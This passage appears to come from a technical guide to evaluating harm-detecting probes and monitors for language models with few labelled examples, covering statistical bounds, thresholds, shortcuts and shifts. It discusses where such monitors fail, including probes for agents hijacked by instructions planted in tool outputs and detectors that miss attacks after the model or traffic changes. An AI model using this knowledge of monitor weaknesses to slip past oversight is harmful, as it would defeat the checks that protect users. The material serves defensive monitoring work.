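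Ten positives may also contain less information than ten because some came from the same incident. Suppose that each incident produced m outputs, and that the noise in any two of them has a correlation of ρ. Averaging n such outputs removes only as much noise as averaging

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the ten positives came from two incidents, with five outputs each and a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 2.4 independent positives. At a separation of 4, the error would rise from 4% to 9% with an effective dimension of 50, and from 35% to 42% with 4,096.

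Labelling individual tokens inflates the sample size even more. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives every token the label of its whole completion. This way, ten responses of 300 tokens would supply 3,000 labelled positives. If the noise in any two tokens of the same response had a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 would be equivalent to only about 33 independent tokens, and longer responses would hardly raise this number. The tokens would still come from at most ten incidents. Many of the labels would also be misleading, because much of a harmful response consists of ordinary words.

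Dependence between examples is most damaging when near-copies appear in both the training and test data. For example, a mean-difference classifier trained on ten independent positives, with a separation of 4 and 4,096 equally noisy activations, would on average score a new positive 0.8 standard deviations above the average negative. But if the noise in a test output has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in one training positive, the classifier would score that output more than 16 standard deviations above the average negative. On a test set full of such copies, the classifier would appear perfect, but its error on new incidents would be 35%.

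Large benchmarks can have this problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) has 805 prompts but only 115 underlying tasks. Each task has a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use one. A random split of the prompts would put versions of the same task in both the training and test sets.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found repeated requests in their tests of safety probes on four families of language models. They had kept the training and test rows separate, but the same request could appear in several rows. They then ran a new study that kept all rows with the same content on the same side of the split. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe that used only the prompt predicted whether the response would be unsafe with an AUROC of 0.983. For the other three models, the AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938. A probe can therefore still score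 well under a strict split. A developer with few positives should do the same by giving every output an incident number and keeping each incident entirely in either the training or the test data.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that separates the positives from the negatives in the collected data but has nothing to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer used harmful requests from AdvBench, which all end with a full stop, and harmless instructions from Alpaca, which usually don't. A rule based only on final punctuation would separate the two collections almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before fitting any direction.

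In the two-Gaussian model, a shortcut adds a second component to the difference between the class means. Suppose harm contributes a separation of 2 and formatting contributes 6 in a perpendicular direction. With unlimited training data, the mean-difference classifier has a separation of 6.3 and would make fewer than one error in a thousand on similar test data. If all outputs in live traffic share the same format, the separation along the learned direction is only 0.63. The error is then 38% even with the best threshold, and collecting more of the same training data would not reduce it. A classifier that ignored formatting would have an error of 16%.

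Sometimes the choice of negative examples creates the shortcut. *TERM* (2026) measured how well attention entropy (how widely a model spreads its attention over the text) separates AdvBench prompts from harmless ones. The separation was high in many layers when the negatives were school mathematics problems. With the same harmful prompts but ordinary harmless instructions as the negatives, it was lower, and close to chance in many layers of the Llama and Qwen models.

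*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what probes learn when the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were over 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases was over 95% accurate in most cases. The probes failed badly on harmful prompts from new collections. The accuracy of one probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% on familiar data to 29% on HarmBench.

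They also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to make the content harmless while keeping the phrasing, for instance by replacing a bomb with bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, the probes classified at least 83% of it correctly. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful collections.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes rely mostly on instructional phrasing and trigger words. Their experiments show this convincingly for probes trained on mismatched collections, but do not show that activations lack better information. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. A safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, while its unsafe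 counterpart asks about killing a person. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt absent from their training data, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

### Word-count baselines and paired examples

The simplest check for a shortcut is to train a word-count classifier on the same data as the probe. If it does about as well, there is no evidence the probe has learned more than vocabulary. The developer should also try classifiers that use length, final punctuation and any formatting the data collection might have introduced. In one of Li and colleagues' earlier tests, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, and the probe beat length in only one of the four model families. In another, item numbers in the prompts were correlated with the labels.

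A word-count classifier's poor result is harder to interpret with only ten positives. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found that word-count baselines were strong on some standard safety benchmarks but got much worse with few labels or when distinctive keywords were missing from the training set. A word-count classifier that has seen "explosive" learns nothing about "detonator", while a probe may respond to both because the language model represents them similarly. The probe could therefore be detecting alarming vocabulary even though the word-count classifier fails.

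Paired examples test for this more directly. For each positive, the developer writes a harmless version with the same topic, length and format, then checks whether the detector gives the harmful version a higher score. A detector that responds only to topic would score both versions about equally. On ten pairs held out of training, a detector that guesses would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Most of the harmful-reply sets and all of the instruction-following sets in Checkervarty's study use such pairs, each with two different replies to the same user message. *OpenSafeIntent* varies the user's intent and keeps the task, level of detail and complexity the same.

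Pairs can also improve training, because the two versions share much of their noise and subtracting one from the other removes it. If the correlation between their noise is ρ, the average difference over ten pairs has a noise covariance of 2(1 − ρ)Σ/10, compared with Σ/10 for ten positives and unlimited unrelated negatives. Ten well-matched negatives therefore estimate the direction better than thousands of random ones if ρ is above one half. At ρ = 0.8, ten pairs estimate it as well as 25 positives with unlimited negatives. With 4,096 equally noisy activations and a separation of 4, this would lower the error from 35% to 28%. The thousands of ordinary negatives are still needed to set the threshold.

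If a developer uses a language model to write the harmless versions, the model should also rewrite the harmful ones without changing their meaning. Otherwise, the model's style would appear in only one class, and the classifier could use it as a new shortcut.

### When the model or the traffic changes

Even a detector without shortcuts may receive different activations after an update to the language model. Tsatsos tested this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, training a probe on XSTest for each and applying it unchanged to two successors. These were the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model.

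The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Under the two-Gaussian model with equal noise, these angles would leave 82% to 86% of the separation in the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was in directions to which the probe gives no weight. Four model families are a small sample, however.

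Changing the prompts hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model did. Tsatsos built an independent test set from 655 toxic prompts, 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful, and 500 ordinary instructions. The probes on the four base models separated the toxic prompts from the harmful-sounding benign ones with AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the best text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts, and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. Matching the alarming words in the training set evidently did not remove every cue that makes a prompt sound harmful.

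The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts when Tsatsos applied them to the distilled models, although the AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. The AUROC can stay the same even when every score rises past the threshold. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the independent set, because those prompts had lower scores. A developer can detect such a shift without new positives by comparing the histogram of recent scores with that of the original negatives, and should then reset the threshold.

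## Testing the detector and setting its threshold

Before putting a detector on live traffic, the developer needs to know whether it beats chance, what share of harmful outputs it misses, and whether its alarms are worth reading. A few held-out harmful examples can show that it beats chance, but putting a tight upper limit on the share it misses takes dozens. The developer can estimate the false-positive rate precisely from harmless examples alone, which are plentiful. Whether the alarms are worth reading also depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful.

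### Ruling out a coin toss

Suppose the developer trains on five of the ten positives, then scores the other five along with five held-out negatives, and every positive scores higher than every negative. If the scores had nothing to do with harm, any five of the ten scored outputs would be equally likely to rank in the top five. There are 252 ways to pick five outputs from ten, and only one picks all five positives, so a useless detector would do this well with a probability of 1/252, or about 0.4%.

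This is a permutation test, in which the developer computes a measure such as the AUROC with the true labels, then shuffles the labels many times and recomputes it after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the true labels. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) uses the common cut-off of 0.05.

The test is more sensitive with thousands of negatives than with five. With five positives, an AUROC of about 0.71 then gives a p-value of 5%. At a separation of 4 and an effective dimension of 50, a mean-difference classifier trained on five positives has an AUROC of 0.99 and would almost always pass. Raising the effective dimension to 4,096 lowers its AUROC to 0.65, and it would pass only about 30% of the time, so failing the test is weak evidence that a detector is useless.

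*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes shuffling only the test labels, which checks one finished detector, from shuffling all the labels and retraining each time, which checks whether the training method can learn anything from this data. Retraining is slower, but it also works with cross-validation, so it can be used when the developer has no positives to set aside for testing. In both cases, outputs from the same incident have to keep the same label as each other when shuffled, or the p-value will be too small. A detector that relies on a shortcut will pass either test.

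### How many harms the detector misses

Suppose a detector catches ten out of ten held-out positives. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)¹⁰, which is 5% when m is 26%. The developer can therefore claim only with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 26% of such harms. If the detector catches five out of five, the limit is 45%.

When there are some misses, the exact binomial bound (also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound) extends the same reasoning. For x misses among n positives, the upper limit is the m that solves

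Σ C(n, i)·mⁱ·(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to x and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. One miss in ten raises the limit from 26% to 39%. The table gives the number of held-out positives a developer needs for stronger claims.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Positives needed with no misses | Positives needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 20% | 14 | 22 |
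| Misses at most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses at most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses at most 1% | 299 | 473 |

Many evaluations instead report the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When a detector catches ten out of ten harmful outputs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, which would mean the detector never misses. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this method is erratic for rates near 0 or 1, particularly in small samples. The method works reasonably well for that paper's example of 264 positives found out of 300. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

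The exact bound assumes that the held-out positives are independent and that the developer fixed the threshold before seeing their scores. Lowering the threshold until the detector catches every one of them invalidates the bound.

### A threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate

A probe's default threshold of 0.5 doesn't control the false alarm rate, because that rate depends on the mix of classes in training. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which negatives' scores follow a standard normal distribution. When positives are twice as common as negatives, the score threshold that minimises total errors is 0.65, which wrongly flags 26% of negatives. A score threshold of 1.65 wrongly flags 5% of negatives whatever the mix.

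Neyman–Pearson classification limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Choosing a threshold that 5% of the available negatives exceed does not reliably keep the true false-positive rate below 5%, because the highest scores in a sample vary by chance. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets. The true rate was above the limit in about half of them, and cross-validation did no better.

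Their solution is to set the threshold a little higher, at one of the held-out negatives' own scores:

1. Set aside n negatives, and train the detector on the other negatives and the positives.
2. Score the n negatives and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j)·(1 − α)ʲ·αⁿ⁻ʲ, where the sum runs from j = k to n and α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate.
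4. Find the lowest k for which v(k) is at most 5%. Use the k-th score as the threshold, and flag only outputs that score strictly above it.

The ideal threshold is the one that exactly a share α of all negatives would exceed. The k-th score is too low only if at least k of the n held-out negatives fall below that threshold. Each negative falls below it with probability 1 − α, so v(k) is the probability that the chosen threshold is too low.

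With 5,000 held-out negatives and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 39th-highest score. Only 38 negatives, or 0.76%, lie above it, which leaves a margin for chance. The strictest threshold the method can choose is the highest score of all, and this is too low with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developer therefore needs at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

negatives, rounded up. This is 59 for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Limits as strict as 0.1% are realistic: the experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used thresholds at which each system refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

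The guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that it needs no minimum number of training examples in either class, so it holds even for a probe trained on five positives. The false-positive limit still holds if the negatives include a few unnoticed harmful outputs. These outputs tend to make the threshold too strict, and *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives a correction for this.

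However, the held-out negatives have to be independent and resemble the outputs that the detector will screen. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied the same kind of rule to probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Gao used 100 cases to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but on new tasks the two main probe-based monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20%. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of only about 0.2% if the new tasks had resembled the old ones. In another experiment, Gao had only 23 independent negatives, which were too few for the rule to set a threshold even with a 10% limit.

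The developer also has to decide what counts as one false alarm. If a detector checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer can account for this by setting the threshold using the highest score from each whole task. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe that scores every token, setting its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of complete harmless agent sessions.

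### Precision when harm is rare

Precision follows from the base rate π, the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

In Llorente-Saguer's study of harmful prompts, a detector had a true-positive rate of 79.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If a detector with those rates screened a million outputs, of which one in 10,000 was harmful, it would catch about 80 of the 100 harmful outputs and flag 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 0.8%, and reviewers would read about 125 false alarms for each harmful output it caught. A precision of 50% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 38,000 held-out negatives.

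In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the evaluations they reviewed. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at its chosen threshold its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and 0.4% if 0.1% were. Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were used as negatives. At a 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% with only ordinary sessions and 3.9% with only sessions designed to look suspicious.

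The detector with the higher ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate is more precise at any base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as detectors of faulty citations, makes this point. A developer who is unsure of the base rate can therefore still rank detectors by precision, but cannot tell how many false alarms reviewers will see for each harmful output.

### Adding a second check

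A slower, more accurate check on the flagged outputs can raise precision considerably. The table continues the example of a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, with a second check assumed to confirm 95% of the harmful outputs it receives. The second row gives the two-Gaussian model's prediction for a stricter threshold.

| System | Harms caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 1% false-positive rate | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
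| Probe alone, 0.1% false-positive rate | 53 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Probe at 1%, second check wrongly confirms 10% | 76 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Probe at 1%, second check wrongly confirms 1% | 76 | 100 | 43% |

The second check runs on only about 1% of outputs, so it can use far more compute per output than the probe. Its error rate has to be measured on harmless outputs that the probe has flagged, because these are harder to classify than average. A second classifier that responds to the same alarming words as the probe would wrongly flag many of them too.

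Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. It missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model on less than 10% of prompts, though the error bars were wide. When harms are very rare, most high-scoring outputs are still harmless, so it is safer to send those to the second check as well. McKenzie and colleagues also recommend using their probes as a first filter.

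### Why AUROC hides the problem

The AUROC is the true-positive rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. The range below 1%, where a detector for rare harms has to operate, contributes at most 0.01 to it. For example, suppose 1% of harmless outputs score above every harmful output and the other 99% score below every harmful output. The AUROC is then 0.99, but the detector catches no harmful outputs at any false-positive rate below 1%.

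Real detectors show milder versions of this. Llorente-Saguer also tested a publicly available 9-billion-parameter safety classifier. It had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while the two-Gaussian model predicts 45%. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, yet caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

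A detector with a higher AUROC can perform worse in use. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% limit it caught 81% of positives instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for a 5% limit failed, lowering the share of positives caught from 72% to 57%.

### Choosing settings without misusing the positives

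A probe's developer has to choose a layer, a way of pooling the tokens and a strength of regularisation. With 32 layers, four pooling methods and five strengths, there are 640 combinations. If the developer tries them all and keeps the one that ranks the held-out positives highest, its score will overstate how well it ranks new positives. Among 100 independent detectors that all perform at chance, the best would on average have an AUROC of about 0.81 on five positives. Real combinations have similar scores, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

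Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on pure noise. Each simulated dataset had 20 examples of each class and 6,000 random features, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They used cross-validation to choose one setting of a classifier similar to the mean-difference classifier. The cross-validation error of the chosen setting averaged 37.8%, and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

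Their solution was nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole tuning process inside each round of testing. With ten positives, the developer would leave one out, choose the settings by cross-validation on the other nine, train a detector with those settings, and score the positive left out. Repeating this for each positive gives ten scores, and no positive has influenced the detector that scores it. The negatives must also be scored by detectors they haven't influenced.

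On pure noise, where the true error is 50%, nested cross-validation gave Varma and Simon an average error of 54.2%. They attribute the excess to training on 39 examples instead of 40, but the size of the training set doesn't affect the true error on noise. A more likely cause is that leaving out an example gives its class one fewer example than the other. The average of that class is then noisier and lies slightly further from any new example, so the classifier is more likely to put the left-out example in the wrong class. A developer can avoid this by using negatives to reset the threshold in every round of cross-validation.

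Features also have to be selected inside each cross-validation round. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that this matters more than choosing other settings inside the rounds. If a developer picks the best SAE features using all ten positives and cross-validates only the final classifier, the performance estimate will be far too optimistic.

| Procedure | Positives in the final training set | Reported performance |
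|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, five positives held out | 5 | Unbiased, and the exact binomial bound applies |
| Fixed settings, cross-validation | 10 | Nearly unbiased, but without an exact bound |
| Cross-validation to choose settings, best score reported | 10 | Too optimistic |
| Nested cross-validation | 10 | Nearly unbiased, but without an exact bound |

The exact bound does not apply to cross-validation because the ten results come from ten different detectors with overlapping training sets. Nested cross-validation doesn't improve the choice of settings, which is mostly luck with nine positives and may change from round to round.

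Fixed settings are therefore the best starting point. Tyagi and Heimersheim used them for their main results, reasoning that a developer with a handful of positives could not spare any for tuning. They also tried choosing the regularisation by cross-validation on a separate pool of labelled examples, which a developer with ten positives would not have. Their published averages for the five best of 13 probe designs are somewhat optimistic as a forecast, because a developer would not know in advance which five to use. Developers can use data from an older harm with hundreds of positives to guide the choice of layer, pooling and regularisation, without using any of the new positives.

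### A worked report for ten positives

Suppose the ten positives in the running example come from ten separate incidents, and the developer has 10,000 negatives and has fixed all the settings using an older harm. Half of the negatives are for training and half for choosing the threshold. The developer must then decide how many positives to hold out. The table assumes a separation of 4, an effective dimension of 50 and a false-positive rate of 1%.

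| Positives for training | Positives for testing | Expected true-positive rate | Chance of catching all test positives | Rate that can be claimed if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 84% | 59% | at least 37% |
| 5 | 5 | 79% | 31% | at least 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 57% | 1% | at least 69% |

An even split is a reasonable compromise. Suppose it gives the most likely result, which is four out of five. The developer could then report the following, with 95% confidence for each limit.

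| Question | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is it better than chance? | Four of five positives score above the 39th-highest of 5,000 negatives | Yes; chance would do this less than once in ten million tests |
| How many harms does it miss? | One miss in five | At most 66% of harms like these |
| How often does it raise false alarms? | The threshold rule with 5,000 negatives | On at most 1% of harmless outputs |
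| Is it useful alone, if one output in 10,000 is harmful? | The precision formula, with a false-positive rate of 1% | No; precision is between 0.3% and 1% |
| Is it useful as a first filter? | It sends about 1% of outputs to a second check | Yes, if the second check is affordable and a high miss rate is acceptable |

These claims do not cover kinds of harm missing from the ten positives, or users who try to evade the detector. The developer may now want to retrain the detector on all ten positives, which under the same assumptions would lower the balanced error from 6% to 4%. The false-positive guarantee still holds if the developer resets the threshold with the 5,000 held-out negatives. The limit on misses applies only to the detector trained on five positives, although the retrained one is probably better.

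The developer should refit the detector and reset the threshold whenever the language model changes. Between updates, the developer can track the false-positive rate without labels. Nearly all alarms are false when harm is this rare, so the share of outputs flagged is almost the same as the false-positive rate. With 100,000 independent outputs a day, a 1% limit on that rate allows about 1,000 alarms, and more than about 1,060 in one day suggests that the true rate has risen above the limit. A sharp fall in alarms is also a warning, because the scores of harmful outputs may have dropped too.

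Resetting the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but may not restore detection. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their detectors to agents with unfamiliar tools, one detector wrongly flagged 50% to 72% of harmless sessions. Resetting its threshold with 200 unlabelled sessions reduced this to an average of 22% to 31%. After the same kind of reset, another detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate. After such a change, the developer needs new positive examples, found without using the detector, to measure how much it misses.
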